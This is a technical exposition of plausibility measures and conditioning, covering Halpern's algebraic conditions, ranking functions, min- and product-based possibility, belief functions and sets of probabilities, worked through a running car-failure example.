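- C3. If Pl(U and V|X) ≤ Pl(U′ and V′|X′) and Pl(V|X) ≥ Pl(V′|X′) > ⊥, then Pl(U|V and X) ≤ Pl(U′|V′ and X′).

C2 produces ⊗ just as DECOMP produces ⊕. Let a be Pl(U|V and X) and b be Pl(V|X), and define a ⊗ b as Pl(U and V|X). If other events give the same a and b, applying C2 in both directions shows that they also give the same product. The product is monotonic, again because C2 uses ≤ and not just =, but C2 doesn't guarantee that it is commutative.

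C3 makes the product invertible. It resembles the rule for fractions that a larger numerator or a smaller denominator cannot lower the result. In terms of ⊗, if a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ e and c ≥ e > ⊥, then a ≤ b. Halpern's cancellation condition Alg4 is the special case where c = e. If ⊗ is monotonic and defined everywhere, Alg4 implies the general condition, because a ⊗ e ≤ a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ e, and cancelling e gives a ≤ b. On a restricted domain this proof can fail, because a ⊗ e may not be meaningful.

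By Friedman and Halpern's Theorem 3.7, C1 and C2 hold exactly when there is a monotonic product that satisfies a limited form of associativity and treats ⊥ and ⊤ as 0 and 1. Given C1 and C2, C3 holds exactly when the product is invertible. C2 and C3 imply C1 except where V has plausibility ⊥ given X, because when V and X are the same on both sides, C2 gives one direction of C1 and C3 gives the other.

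For multiplication, limited associativity means that (a ⊗ b) ⊗ c = a ⊗ (b ⊗ c) when the three values come from one chain of conditions: a = Pl(U|V and X and Y), b = Pl(V|X and Y) and c = Pl(X|Y). Then a ⊗ b is the plausibility of "U and V" given "X and Y", and multiplying by c gives the plausibility of "U and V and X" given Y. Computing b ⊗ c first and then multiplying a by the result gives the same plausibility. If a, b and c do not come from one such chain, the two groupings can differ.

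Fine also claimed that the product is fully associative, as did Darwiche and Ginsberg. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) gives a measure on twelve worlds for which no associative product exists, and uses it against Richard Cox's argument for probability as well. Fine allowed conditioning only on events from a collection that is closed under intersection and excludes the empty set, so no two conditions could be disjoint. Halpern meets that restriction by adding a thirteenth world that belongs to every condition, so the counterexample applies to Fine's framework.

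Requiring DECOMP separately for each condition gives a sum of conditional plausibilities for each condition, but these sums may differ. Friedman and Halpern therefore also state a version of DECOMP that compares unions under different conditions, which yields the single ⊕ that Alg1 requires. They report that even this version, together with C1 to C3, does not guarantee that ⊗ distributes over ⊕. Halpern's later definition includes distributivity as a separate condition, Alg3.

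### Extending an ordering of worlds to events

People often order worlds by plausibility but have no view about larger events. Suppose a car won't start, and the driver knows that exactly one of three causes is to blame: a flat battery, an empty tank or a broken starter. She finds the battery more plausible than the tank, and the tank more plausible than the starter. How should she compare "tank or starter" with other events?

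By Theorem 3.5 of Friedman and Halpern's paper, any assignment of ordered plausibilities to worlds extends to a decomposable measure on events. The extension may need values outside the original scale. Its sum is defined for every pair of values and is commutative, associative and monotonic. With finitely many worlds, we can think of an event's value as the list of its worlds' plausibilities. Adding two values then means joining their lists, so the grouping makes no difference. Someone who starts from worlds can therefore choose a measure with an associative sum, so the six-world measure is no obstacle to them.

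The extension is minimal in the sense that if it ranks U no higher than V, then so does every other decomposable measure that ranks the worlds as the driver does. For example, "tank or starter" cannot be more plausible than "battery or tank". Replacing the starter with the tank and the tank with the battery turns the first event into the second, and by DECOMP these replacements cannot lower the plausibility.

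But the ordering of the worlds doesn't determine whether "battery" is more likely than "tank or starter". If the three causes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the battery is more likely than the other two together. If they have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it is less likely, though the order of the worlds is the same. The minimal extension leaves the two events incomparable. This is a reasonable default for a driver who has given only an ordering, but it may leave her without an answer when she has to choose which part to check.

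### Extending a measure to conditional plausibilities

If we have a plausibility for every event and want conditional plausibilities, C1 already determines the order of events under each single condition. Friedman and Halpern prove that if two conditional measures satisfy C1 and order events the same way unconditionally, they also order them the same way given any V. The two measures may still disagree when comparing events under different conditions, and defining a product requires those comparisons.

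Theorem 3.8 provides a conditional measure for every plausibility measure, with a product that is defined for all pairs of values and is commutative, associative, monotonic and invertible. If the original measure is decomposable, the conditional one also has a sum that is defined everywhere, and the product distributes over it. The sum is associative if the original measure had an associative one. We can therefore start with only an ordering of worlds and apply Theorem 3.5 and then Theorem 3.8 to get operations with nearly all the familiar properties of addition and multiplication.

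This extension is minimal as well, and the usual conditional probabilities are not, because they add comparisons that the order of events does not force. Consider two drivers who assign these probabilities to the three causes:

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tank | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Starter | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Tank, given "tank or starter" | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Battery, given "battery or tank" | 0.67 | 0.71 |

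The drivers order all eight events in the same way, but the first considers the tank given "tank or starter" more likely than the battery given "battery or tank", and the second considers it less likely. Each driver's conditional probabilities have a suitable product, so the order of events does not determine which is more likely. In the minimal extension, these two conditional plausibilities are incomparable.

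The same thing happens with ranks, where the usual conditional rank of U given V is the rank of "U and V" minus the rank of V. Suppose the battery, the tank and the starter have ranks 0, 1 and 3. Then the starter has rank 2 given "tank or starter", and the tank has rank 1 given "battery or tank". If we change the tank's rank from 1 to 2, every event keeps its place in the order, but the starter's conditional rank becomes 1 and the tank's becomes 2. Probabilities and ranks thus contain information about ratios or differences that a bare ordering lacks. The extra comparisons are justified only if the person has that information.

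Conditional possibilities obtained by division also add comparisons. Those whose product is the minimum have a further problem. Under this definition, the possibility of U given V is 1 if "U and V" is as possible as V, and otherwise it is simply the possibility of "U and V". Friedman and Halpern take three nested events, with A inside B and B inside C, whose possibilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The possibility of "A and B" given C factors in two ways:

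Poss(A|B) ⊗ Poss(B|C) = 1/4 ⊗ 1/2, and Poss(B|A) ⊗ Poss(A|C) = 1 ⊗ 1/4.

The two products must be equal, and both minimums are 1/4. But if ⊗ were defined everywhere and commutative, we could write the first product as 1/2 ⊗ 1/4. Cancelling 1/4 would then give 1/2 = 1. So no product for these conditional possibilities can be both commutative and invertible on all pairs of values. The minimum is commutative everywhere but invertible only on the meaningful combinations.

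Operations defined everywhere are useful when we have to build a measure from its parts. In *A Qualitative Markov Assumption and Its Implications for Belief Change*, Friedman and Halpern consider a system that starts in a known state and moves between states, where the plausibility of each step depends only on the current state. They assume a sum and a product defined for all values, and require the plausibilities of the steps out of each state to add up to ⊤. Exactly one conditional plausibility measure of this kind then fits the given step plausibilities. Multiplying the plausibilities of the steps gives the plausibility of each initial stretch of history, and adding these gives the plausibilities of larger events. We start with only the values of single steps, so we cannot check beforehand which combinations will be meaningful.

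## How do ranking functions and possibility measures add and multiply?

Ranking functions and possibility measures both satisfy all four of Halpern's algebraic conditions. The sum of two ranks is the smaller one, and the sum of two possibilities is the larger one. Ranks have a single product, ordinary addition. Possibility theory has two products in common use, multiplication and the minimum, and they give different answers once the driver's car has failed to start.

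### Ranks as powers of a small number

Ranking functions take the smaller of two numbers where probability adds them, and add them where probability multiplies them. Both rules follow if a rank is an order of magnitude. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, start from the way an engineer gets a rough answer, by keeping only the first significant digit of each number. They go further and keep only the position of that digit. Formally, they write each probability as a polynomial in a small number ε, add and multiply the polynomials exactly, and take the lowest exponent of ε in the result as the rank.

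The driver's probabilities for a cold morning fit this scheme if ε is 0.1. P(b) = 0.1 is then ε, P(f|b) = 0.9 is 1 − ε, and P(f|not b) = 0.01 is ε². Multiplying them out gives the four worlds:

| World | Probability as a polynomial | Value for ε = 0.1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery flat, car fails | ε − ε² | 0.09 | 1 |
| Battery flat, car starts | ε² | 0.01 | 2 |
| Battery sound, car fails | ε² − ε³ | 0.009 | 2 |
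| Battery sound, car starts | 1 − ε − ε² + ε³ | 0.891 | 0 |

When ε is very small, the lowest power outweighs all the others. Suppose one probability begins with cεᵐ and another with dεⁿ, where c and d are positive. The rules for ranks then follow from the rules for probabilities:

- The sum of the two probabilities begins with the smaller power. (If m = n, the coefficients add up to c + d, which cannot be 0.) So the union of two disjoint events has rank min(m, n).
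- The product begins with cdεᵐ⁺ⁿ, so multiplying probabilities means adding ranks.
- The quotient begins with (c/d)εᵐ⁻ⁿ, so dividing probabilities means subtracting ranks.

Applied to conditional probability, the last rule gives Spohn's conditional ranks:

κ(U|V) = κ(U and V) − κ(V), provided that κ(V) is not ∞.

The highest and lowest probabilities also fit this pattern. W has probability 1, which is ε⁰, so its rank is 0. The empty set has probability 0, which contains no power of ε, and its rank is ∞.

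Spohn knew of this link between ranks and infinitesimal probabilities, but according to Goldszmidt and Pearl he considered it formally rather than conceptually interesting. He had introduced ranks to represent plain belief. The derivation explains why minimum and addition are used together, but a person can use ranks without assuming that they come from probabilities.

### The car in ranks

A driver using ranks must supply four numbers, whereas she needed only three with probabilities. She sets κ(b) = 1, κ(f|b) = 0, κ(not f|b) = 1 and κ(f|not b) = 2. Because W has rank 0, an event and its complement cannot both have positive ranks. So κ(b) = 1 implies κ(not b) = 0, and κ(f|not b) = 2 implies κ(not f|not b) = 0. But κ(f|b) = 0 does not determine κ(not f|b). If she had also set that to 0, she would have no opinion about whether a car with a flat battery starts.

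Reasoning by cases now uses minimum and addition:

κ(f) = min(κ(f|b) + κ(b), κ(f|not b) + κ(not b)) = min(0 + 1, 2 + 0) = 1.

When the car fails, she subtracts this rank from the rank of each explanation:

κ(b|f) = 1 − 1 = 0 and κ(not b|f) = 2 − 1 = 1.

Before turning the key, she disbelieved to degree 1 that the battery was flat, but now she disbelieves to degree 1 that it is sound. On Goldszmidt and Pearl's suggested verbal scale, she believes that the battery is flat, and she would strongly believe it if a sound battery had rank 2. The exact probabilities are 1/(1 + ε) for a flat battery and ε/(1 + ε) for a sound one, or about 0.91 and 0.09, and their orders of magnitude are the ranks 0 and 1.

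With ranks, the driver does not have to choose between 0.01 and 0.02 for P(f|not b), a choice she could not justify. In powers of ε, the two values are ε² and 2ε², so both have rank 2 and the rest of the calculation is the same.

The same coarseness can make comparisons wrong, because the minimum is an idempotent sum (a ⊕ a = a). Suppose a flat battery has probability 0.1, and a car with a sound battery can fail in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with probability 0.01. Together these twenty failures have probability 0.2, twice that of a flat battery. But each has rank 2, and the minimum of twenty 2s is still 2, so a flat battery, with rank 1, remains more plausible than all of them together. This is correct if ε is infinitesimal, because no finite number of terms of size ε² adds up to ε, but with ε = 0.1, ten such terms are enough. Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge that small doubts do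 not accumulate, as in the lottery paradox, but consider this tolerable in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are short.

### Conditioning on what one disbelieves

The formula for conditional ranks fails only when V has rank ∞, and a person can firmly disbelieve something without giving it that rank. If the driver who had a new battery fitted yesterday sets κ(b) = 5 and keeps her conditional ranks, "flat and fails" has rank 5 and "flat and starts" has rank 6. When a tester shows that the battery is flat, she subtracts 5 from each and gets 0 and 1, whereas conditional probability gave her 0/0. The new ranks form a ranking function, so she can handle a second surprise in the same way, as Spohn required.

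Plain conditioning gives rank ∞ to every world outside V, so she could never come to accept that the tester was faulty. The possibility theorists Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, describe a milder rule of Spohn's that avoids this problem. To learn an event A with firmness n, she gives each world in A its rank conditional on A, and each world outside A its rank conditional on "not A" plus n. If she starts from the ranks in the table and trusts the tester to degree 2, "flat and fails" gets rank 0, "flat and starts" 1, "sound and starts" 2 and "sound and fails" 4. She now believes that the battery is flat, but a better tester could still change her mind.

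When κ(V) is ∞, Halpern leaves the conditional rank κ(U|V) undefined. Huber (2006), in *Ranking functions and rankings on languages*, sets it to 0 for every non-empty U, while Goldszmidt and Pearl set it to ∞. Setting it to ∞ violates Halpern's condition CPl2, which requires W to have the greatest plausibility given V. Huber's rule gives rank 0 to a non-empty event that shares no worlds with V, which violates Halpern's CPl4 because that condition requires such an event to have the same rank given V as the empty set.

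### Checking the four conditions

For ranks, ⊥ is ∞, ⊤ is 0, and "less plausible" means "larger". Halpern allows conditioning on exactly the events of finite rank. If V and κ(U|V) both have finite values, so does "U and V", and the measure is therefore acceptable. He leaves most of the remaining checks to the reader, but they are short:

- Alg1. The least surprising world in "U or U′" that lies in V is also the least surprising such world in one of the two events. Subtracting κ(V) from both ranks does not change which is smaller, so κ(U or U′|V) = min(κ(U|V), κ(U′|V)).
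- Alg2. Write r for the rank of "V and V′". Then κ(U|V and V′) is κ(U and V and V′) − r, and κ(V|V′) is r − κ(V′). In the sum of the two, r drops out, which leaves κ(U and V|V′).
- Alg3. Adding a to several numbers does not change which is smallest, so a + min(b₁, …, bₙ) = min(a + b₁, …, a + bₙ).
- Alg4. If a + c ≥ b + c and c is finite, then a ≥ b.

Distributivity and cancellation hold here for all ranks, so there is no need to check which combinations are meaningful. This makes ranks simpler to work with than probabilities, which cannot sum to more than 1. Alg1 also holds for overlapping events. For example, the rank of "the battery is flat or the car fails" is min(1, 1) = 1, with no correction needed for the world that belongs to both events.

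### From ranks to possibilities

A possibility measure runs the other way, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, note that a⁻ᵏ turns every rank k into a possibility, for any a greater than 1. With a = 10, each further step in rank divides the possibility by ten:

| World | Rank | Possibility |
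|---|---|---|
| Battery flat, car fails | 1 | 0.1 |
| Battery flat, car starts | 2 | 0.01 |
| Battery sound, car fails | 2 | 0.01 |
| Battery sound, car starts | 0 | 1 |

The smallest rank corresponds to the largest possibility, so minimum becomes maximum. Adding exponents multiplies the powers, so addition becomes multiplication. Subtraction becomes division, which gives product-based conditioning:

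Poss(U|V) = Poss(U and V) / Poss(V), provided that Poss(V) is not 0.

The formula κ = −log₁₀ Poss converts possibilities back to ranks. The logarithm turns each of the four checks for ranks into a check for product-based possibility. For example, distributivity becomes a × max(b₁, …, bₙ) = max(a × b₁, …, a × bₙ), and cancellation becomes division by a positive number. Again, both hold for all pairs of values, whether or not the values are powers of ten.

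Not every possibility can be converted to a rank, because a possibility of 0.5 would have the rank 0.301, which is not a whole number. Dubois and Prade therefore regard ranking theory as formally part of numerical possibility theory.

For the car, Poss(f) = max(1 × 0.1, 0.01 × 1) = 0.1. After the failure, Poss(b|f) = 0.1/0.1 = 1 and Poss(not b|f) = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. These equal 10⁰ and 10⁻¹, matching the ranks 0 and 1. They add up to more than 1, which is allowed because only their maximum has to be 1.

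### The minimum as a product

The economist G. L. S. Shackle had used another rule decades earlier. He worked with degrees of potential surprise and took the surprise at "A and B" to be the larger of two degrees: the surprise at A, and the surprise at B should A prove true. On a scale of possibility, the larger surprise is the smaller possibility, and Shackle's rule becomes

Poss(U and V) = min(Poss(U|V), Poss(V)).

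Unlike the equation with multiplication, the equation with min can have many solutions. For the sound battery, it is 0.01 = min(x, 0.1), which only x = 0.01 solves. For the flat battery, it is 0.1 = min(x, 0.1), which any x from 0.1 to 1 solves. Dubois and Prade take the largest solution, following a principle of minimal specificity, by which one should not treat anything as less possible than the information requires. Halpern's coherence condition CPl5 leads to the same choice. "Flat and fails" is exactly as possible as "fails", so once the failure is known, "flat" must be as possible as "fails", which then has possibility 1.

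So min-based conditioning gives Poss(b|f) = 1, as before, but Poss(not b|f) = 0.01, where product-based conditioning gave 0.1.

Before the failure, "flat and fails" had ten times the possibility of "sound and fails". Product-based conditioning divides both by 0.1, which preserves the ratio. Min-based conditioning raises the more possible explanation to 1 and leaves the other at 0.01, so the ratio becomes a hundred to one. Possibility theorists recommend the minimum for scales on which numbers only label levels and their ratios have no meaning. The larger ratio therefore does not mean that the driver is now more convinced that the battery is flat.

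Both rules rank the flat battery above the sound one after the failure. Their rankings differ only when the driver compares plausibilities under different conditions. For example, she might compare the possibility of a flat battery before she turned the key, which was 0.1, with that of a sound battery now that the car has failed. The latter is also 0.1 under product-based conditioning, but only 0.01 under min-based conditioning.

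### How the minimum can satisfy cancellation

Alg1 holds for min-based conditioning because a union is as possible as V exactly when at least one of its parts is. The union and that part then both get 1. Otherwise, conditioning changes none of the values, so the union's value is still the maximum of its parts' values.

For Alg2, suppose first that "U and V and V′" is as possible as "V and V′". Then Poss(U|V and V′) is 1, so the minimum is Poss(V|V′), which equals Poss(U and V|V′). If "U and V and V′" is less possible, then Poss(U|V and V′) and Poss(U and V|V′) both equal its possibility, and taking the minimum with Poss(V|V′) leaves that value unchanged. Distributivity holds for all values because min(a, max(b₁, b₂)) equals the larger of min(a, b₁) and min(a, b₂).

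The remaining property, cancellation, depends on the fact that a pair (a, c) arises from events only if a is smaller than c or a = 1. Halpern derives this from the definition. Let a be Poss(U|V and V′) and c be Poss(V|V′). If a is not 1, it is the possibility of "U and V and V′", which is less than the possibility of "V and V′". Since c is either the possibility of "V and V′" or 1, a is smaller than c.

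Suppose that min(a, c) ≤ min(b, c), and that the pairs (a, c) and (b, c) both arise. If b = 1, then a ≤ b. If b is not 1, then b < c, so min(b, c) = b. Then min(a, c) ≤ b < c, so min(a, c) = a. Hence a ≤ b, as Alg4 requires.

The restriction also limits which numbers the driver may supply. In the product-based system, the conditional possibility that the car starts given a flat battery is 0.1. If she used this number in the min-based system, "flat and starts" would have possibility min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1. But "flat" also has possibility 0.1, so the definition would make the conditional possibility 1, not 0.1. No events therefore produce the pair (0.1, 0.1). In the min-based system, a conditional possibility of 0.01 fits the possibilities she assigned.

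Meaningful pairs are not symmetric either, since (0.01, 0.1) arises but (0.1, 0.01) does not. This is why no extension of the min-based product to all pairs is both commutative and invertible. In Friedman and Halpern's example, the nested events A, B and C, with possibilities 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, gave the factorings 1/4 ⊗ 1/2 and 1 ⊗ 1/4, which share the factor 1/4.

The trouble arises because min-based conditioning leaves an event's possibility unchanged whenever the event is less possible than its condition. In Friedman and Halpern's example, A has possibility 1/4 given B and also given C, although C is more possible than B. (The same feature makes A independent of B without making B independent of A.) Product-based conditioning gives A possibility 1/2 given B and 1/3 given C. The two factorings are then 1/2 × 2/3 and 1 × 1/3. They no longer share a factor that could be canceled, so swapping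 the factors causes no problem.

### The case for each form of conditioning

Possibility theorists use the two products for different kinds of scales. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, assign the minimum to qualitative scales, where only the order of the values matters, and multiplication to quantitative ones. *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) likewise treats the minimum as the only choice in a purely ordinal framework.

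Benferhat and Kreinovich, in *Why Min-Based Conditioning*, tried to turn this into a theorem. They consider an expert who can order the worlds by possibility but attaches no meaning to the numbers, and who then learns that some worlds are excluded. They place six requirements on the new degrees:

- The old degrees of the excluded worlds make no difference.
- If one remaining world was more possible than another, it stays more possible.
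- Remaining worlds that were equally possible stay equally possible.
- If one assignment of degrees is at least as high as another on every remaining world, it is still at least as high afterwards.
- Adding or removing a world of degree 0 does not affect the others.
- Stretching the scale in any way that preserves the order gives the same result before conditioning as after it.

The last requirement expresses the idea that only the order of the values matters, and product-based conditioning fails it. Suppose a stretch leaves 0, 0.01 and 1 in place and moves 0.1 to 0.5. If the driver conditions on the failure first, the sound battery gets 0.1, which the stretch then moves to 0.5. If she stretches first, it gets 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Min-based conditioning gives 0.01 whichever she does first. With product-based conditioning, squaring every value would not cause a mismatch, since it only doubles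 the ranks, but most stretches do.

The proof uses stretches that keep the existing degrees fixed and move every number that lies between them. Conditioning must give the same result with and without such a stretch, so each new degree must be one of the old ones, or 0 or 1. The remaining requirements then leave every degree unchanged except the highest, which must become 1.

The theorem needs a small correction, because min-based conditioning violates the fourth requirement as stated. Suppose two worlds remain, with degrees 0.5 and 0.3 in one assignment and 0.6 and 0.7 in another. Both degrees are higher in the second assignment, but after conditioning, the first world has degree 1 in the first assignment and only 0.6 in the second. The requirement only needs to apply to assignments that have the same most possible worlds among those remaining. Min-based conditioning satisfies this weaker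 version, which is all the proof needs.

On a numerical scale, Dubois and Prade argue for multiplication because it preserves the continuity of the possibility measure. Suppose the possibility of "sound and fails" rises from 0.01 towards 0.1, which is the possibility of a failure. Under product-based conditioning, the possibility that the battery is sound given a failure rises smoothly from 0.1 towards 1. Under min-based conditioning, it rises from 0.01 to just below 0.1, then jumps to 1 when the two possibilities become equal. It is hard to accept that so small a change has so large an effect if one takes the numbers seriously.

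Dubois and Prade also point out that min-based conditioning cannot strengthen a hypothesis only partly. If evidence raises the possibility of an event, it raises it to 1, because any other conditional value is the possibility of the event's intersection with the evidence, which cannot exceed the event's original possibility. For example, seeing a car fail should count somewhat in favour of the hypothesis that the battery is sound and the car fails. Product-based conditioning raises the possibility of this hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.1, while min-based conditioning leaves it at 0.01. Multiplication also has the advantage of agreeing with Dempster's rule of conditioning in the theory of belief functions.

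Ranks belong on the numerical side of this division because conditional ranks depend on the differences between ranks and not only on their order, even though ranks are whole numbers and researchers often apply them to qualitative problems. Dubois and Prade conclude that ranking theory is not really qualitative. Goldszmidt and Pearl call their calculus semi-qualitative. Its steps are equal because each one multiplies a probability by ε. Anyone who uses ranks without that interpretation needs another reason to treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2.

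## Do sets of probabilities and belief functions have a sum and a product?

A single rank or degree of possibility for each event is enough to define a sum and a product. Lower probabilities and belief functions also give each event a single number, but no sum or product works for them in general. Halpern defined both operations for sets of probabilities by giving each event a separate number for every measure in the set.

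### Why lower and upper probabilities do not add

Suppose the car will not start and the driver asks two mechanics, Ana and Ben, why. There are five possible causes, and only one can be to blame.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Corroded terminals | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Empty tank | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Clogged fuel filter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
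| Something else | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Battery or terminals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tank or filter | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each of the first four causes has lower probability 0.1 and upper probability 0.3. If lower probability had a sum, 0.1 ⊕ 0.1 would have to be 0.4 for the electrical faults and 0.2 for the fuel faults. For upper probability, 0.3 ⊕ 0.3 would have to be both 0.4 and 0.6. Pairing the two bounds does not help, because all four causes have the same pair.

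The bounds don't show who holds which opinion. Ana gives the low figure for the battery and Ben gives it for the terminals, so neither thinks both are unlikely. But Ana gives the low figure for both the tank and the filter.

Lower and upper probability each satisfy Pl1 to Pl3, so both are plausibility measures, but they can order events in opposite ways. In this example, an electrical fault has the higher lower probability, while a fuel fault has the higher upper probability. Halpern also treats the pair of bounds as a single value, and ranks one pair below another if its upper bound is at most the other's lower bound. As printed, this ordering violates Pl3. "Battery" has bounds 0.1 and 0.3, and the larger event "battery or tank" has bounds 0.2 and 0.6, so "battery" does not rank below it, because 0.3 is greater than 0.2. Comparing lower bounds with lower bounds and upper bounds with upper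 bounds avoids the problem.

The product fails for the same reason as the sum. Suppose that Ana gives a flat battery and an empty tank probability 0.2 each, and Ben gives them 0.5 each. Given a flat battery, Ana thinks a warning light has probability 0.5 and Ben thinks 0.2. Given an empty tank, these two figures are swapped. The lower probability of each fault is then 0.2, and so is the lower probability of the light given each fault. But "light and flat battery" has probability 0.1 for both mechanics, while "light and empty tank" has probability 0.04 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. The lower probabilities of these two events are therefore 0.1 and 0.04, and 0.2 ⊗ 0.2 would have to equal both.

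### Belief functions and necessity measures

A belief function is a special kind of lower probability. Bel(U) is the lowest probability that any measure consistent with Bel assigns to U, a result that Dempster already knew and that Fagin and Halpern (2013) restate in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*. For the misshapen coin, whose belief function violated DECOMP, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is consistent with Bel, so heads and tails both have belief 0.

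Necessity measures fail in the same way, as Friedman and Halpern point out. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility of its complement, so an event is necessary to the extent that it would be surprising if it didn't happen. If a driver considers a flat battery and a sound one both fully possible, each has necessity 0, while "flat or sound" has necessity 1. The sum for possibility measures is the maximum, so a measure can have a sum even if its dual doesn't.

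The Dempster-Shafer plausibility Pls(U) = 1 − Bel(not U) has no sum either. Suppose half the evidence shows only that the cause is the battery, the tank or the starter, and the other half points to the terminals. Each of the four causes then has Pls 0.5. "Battery or tank" also has 0.5, because the same half of the evidence supports both, but "starter or terminals" has 1.

### Conditioning belief functions

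Changing the rule for conditioning does not give belief functions both a sum and a product. Fagin and Halpern compare two rules using the three prisoners puzzle. A jailer will pardon one of the prisoners A, B and C, chosen at random, and execute the others. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names B. How likely is it now that A will live?

If C has the pardon, the jailer has to name B, and if B has it, he has to name C. If A has it, he can name either, and the story does not give the probability α that he names B. The probability that A lives, given that the jailer names B, is (α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α/(1 + α). This ranges from 0 to 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1.

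Fagin and Halpern's rule conditions every measure consistent with Bel and takes the lowest result. They prove that whenever Bel(V) is positive,

Bel(U|V) = Bel(U and V) / (Bel(U and V) + Pls(not U and V)),

and that the result is again a belief function. "A lives and the jailer names B" has belief 0 and Pls 1/3. "C lives and the jailer names B" has 1/3 for both. The belief that A lives is therefore 0 and its Pls is 1/2, which matches the range from the direct calculation.

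Dempster's rule instead divides Pls(U and V) by Pls(V). "The jailer names B" has Pls 2/3, so A's survival gets Pls 1/2. C's survival also gets 1/2, so the belief in A's survival is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the interval shrinks to a point. Fagin and Halpern explain that this answer would be right if the jailer named B whenever he could, so that α = 1.

Halpern notes that neither rule gives an algebraic measure, and the puzzle shows why. By symmetry, each rule gives the same belief in A's survival whether the jailer names B or C. Under an algebraic measure, an event with the same plausibility in every case must have that plausibility overall. But A's survival has belief 1/3 beforehand, and in both cases its belief becomes 1/2 under Dempster's rule and 0 under Fagin and Halpern's.

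Fagin and Halpern object to Dempster's rule because it violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if belief in an event would be at least 1/2 whether or not something else is true, it should be at least 1/2 already. Their own rule obeys the principle, since 1/3 is not less than 0. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) calls such comparisons inappropriate because Dempster's rule is not justified by sets of probabilities. *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) likewise treats Bel as a degree of certainty, for which 0 means uncertainty, and derives the rule from axioms that don't involve underlying probabilities. The dispute is partly about what the numbers mean. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) denies that any one operation is "the" update of an imprecise probability model.

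Dempster's rule has the algebraic advantage that multiplication serves as a product for Pls, because the rule divides one Pls by another. Only the sum is missing. Dempster's rule also gives the same result whichever of two pieces of evidence comes first. Fagin and Halpern's rule does not, because taking bounds after each step loses information. For example, if every measure in a set gives a and b the same probability, somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2, the bounds preserve the range but not the fact that the two probabilities are equal.

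### One probability for each measure

With Halpern's lists of probabilities as plausibility values, a flat battery has the value (0.1, 0.3) for Ana and Ben, and corroded terminals have (0.3, 0.1). The bounds are the same but the lists differ. The sum now adds the entries separately:

(0.1, 0.3) ⊕ (0.3, 0.1) = (0.4, 0.4), and (0.1, 0.3) ⊕ (0.1, 0.3) = (0.2, 0.6).

The product ⊗ multiplies the pairs component by component. In the warning-light example, (0.5, 0.2) ⊗ (0.2, 0.5) = (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5) ⊗ (0.2, 0.5) = (0.04, 0.25).

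If the set contains infinitely many measures, the list becomes a function. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, the tosses are independent, and the probability α of heads could be any number strictly between 0 and 1. "Two heads" has the value α², and "heads on the first toss" has the value α. Two heads is less likely under every measure, so Halpern's entry-by-entry ordering ranks it lower, although both events have lower probability 0 and upper probability 1.

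Conditioning needs more care because Ben gives "something else" probability 0. Suppose Ana splits the 0.4 she gives it equally between a broken starter and a faulty immobiliser. Given "something else", a broken starter has probability 0.5 for Ana and no defined probability for Ben. Halpern writes this as (0.5, \*), where \* means "undefined", and allows conditioning on any event that at least one measure gives positive probability.

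With these marks, more than one list corresponds to ⊥, and more than one to ⊤. For example, the empty set has the value (0, \*) given "something else" but (0, 0) unconditionally, and CPl1 requires the two to be the same. Halpern therefore merges all lists that contain only 0s and \*s into a single ⊥, and all those that contain only 1s and \*s into a single ⊤. No list belongs to both groups, because at least one entry must be a number.

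Multiplication must also give \* × 0 = 0. By Alg2, the unconditional value of a broken starter is (0.5, \*) ⊗ (0.4, 0), which must be (0.2, 0) because Ben thinks a broken starter is impossible. Distributivity requires the same rule. The starter and the immobiliser together make up "something else", so their conditional values add to (1, \*), which is ⊤, and ⊤ ⊗ (0.4, 0) = (0.4, 0). If \* × 0 were \*, multiplying before adding would give (0.4, \*). Halpern sets \* × \* = \* for the case where a measure already gives the wider condition probability 0.

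Cancellation again depends on which combinations are meaningful. Both (0.5, 0.3) ⊗ (0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.9) ⊗ (0.4, 0) equal (0.2, 0), so unrestricted cancellation would make 0.3 equal to 0.9. But neither product can arise from events, because Ben has no probabilities conditional on an event he considers impossible, and his entry in the left-hand factor would be \*.

The lists also restore coherence. In Halpern's three-world example, where conditional lower probability violates CPl5, a and b have the lists (0, 2/3) and (0, 1/3), so a is already more plausible before c is ruled out.

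### The cost of keeping every measure

Lower probability can compare any two events, but lists often cannot. Of the ten pairs of single causes in Ana and Ben's table, three are equally plausible and seven are incomparable. Consulting a third mechanic could make more pairs incomparable but could never make any of these seven comparable. Events under different conditions are comparable even less often, because two lists other than ⊥ and ⊤ are comparable only if they have \* in the same places. So (0.5, \*) is incomparable with (0.1, 0.1), although the only mechanic with an opinion in both cases gives the first event the higher probability.

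Leaving the question open is reasonable if the driver has no grounds for preferring one mechanic to the other, but it is harder to defend when the evidence favors one of them. Suppose an event occurs to which Ana gave probability 0.5 and Ben gave 0.001. Conditioning updates their probabilities separately and still gives Ben's as much weight as Ana's. Peter Walley told Halpern that the real problem with the representation is that it does not enable learning.

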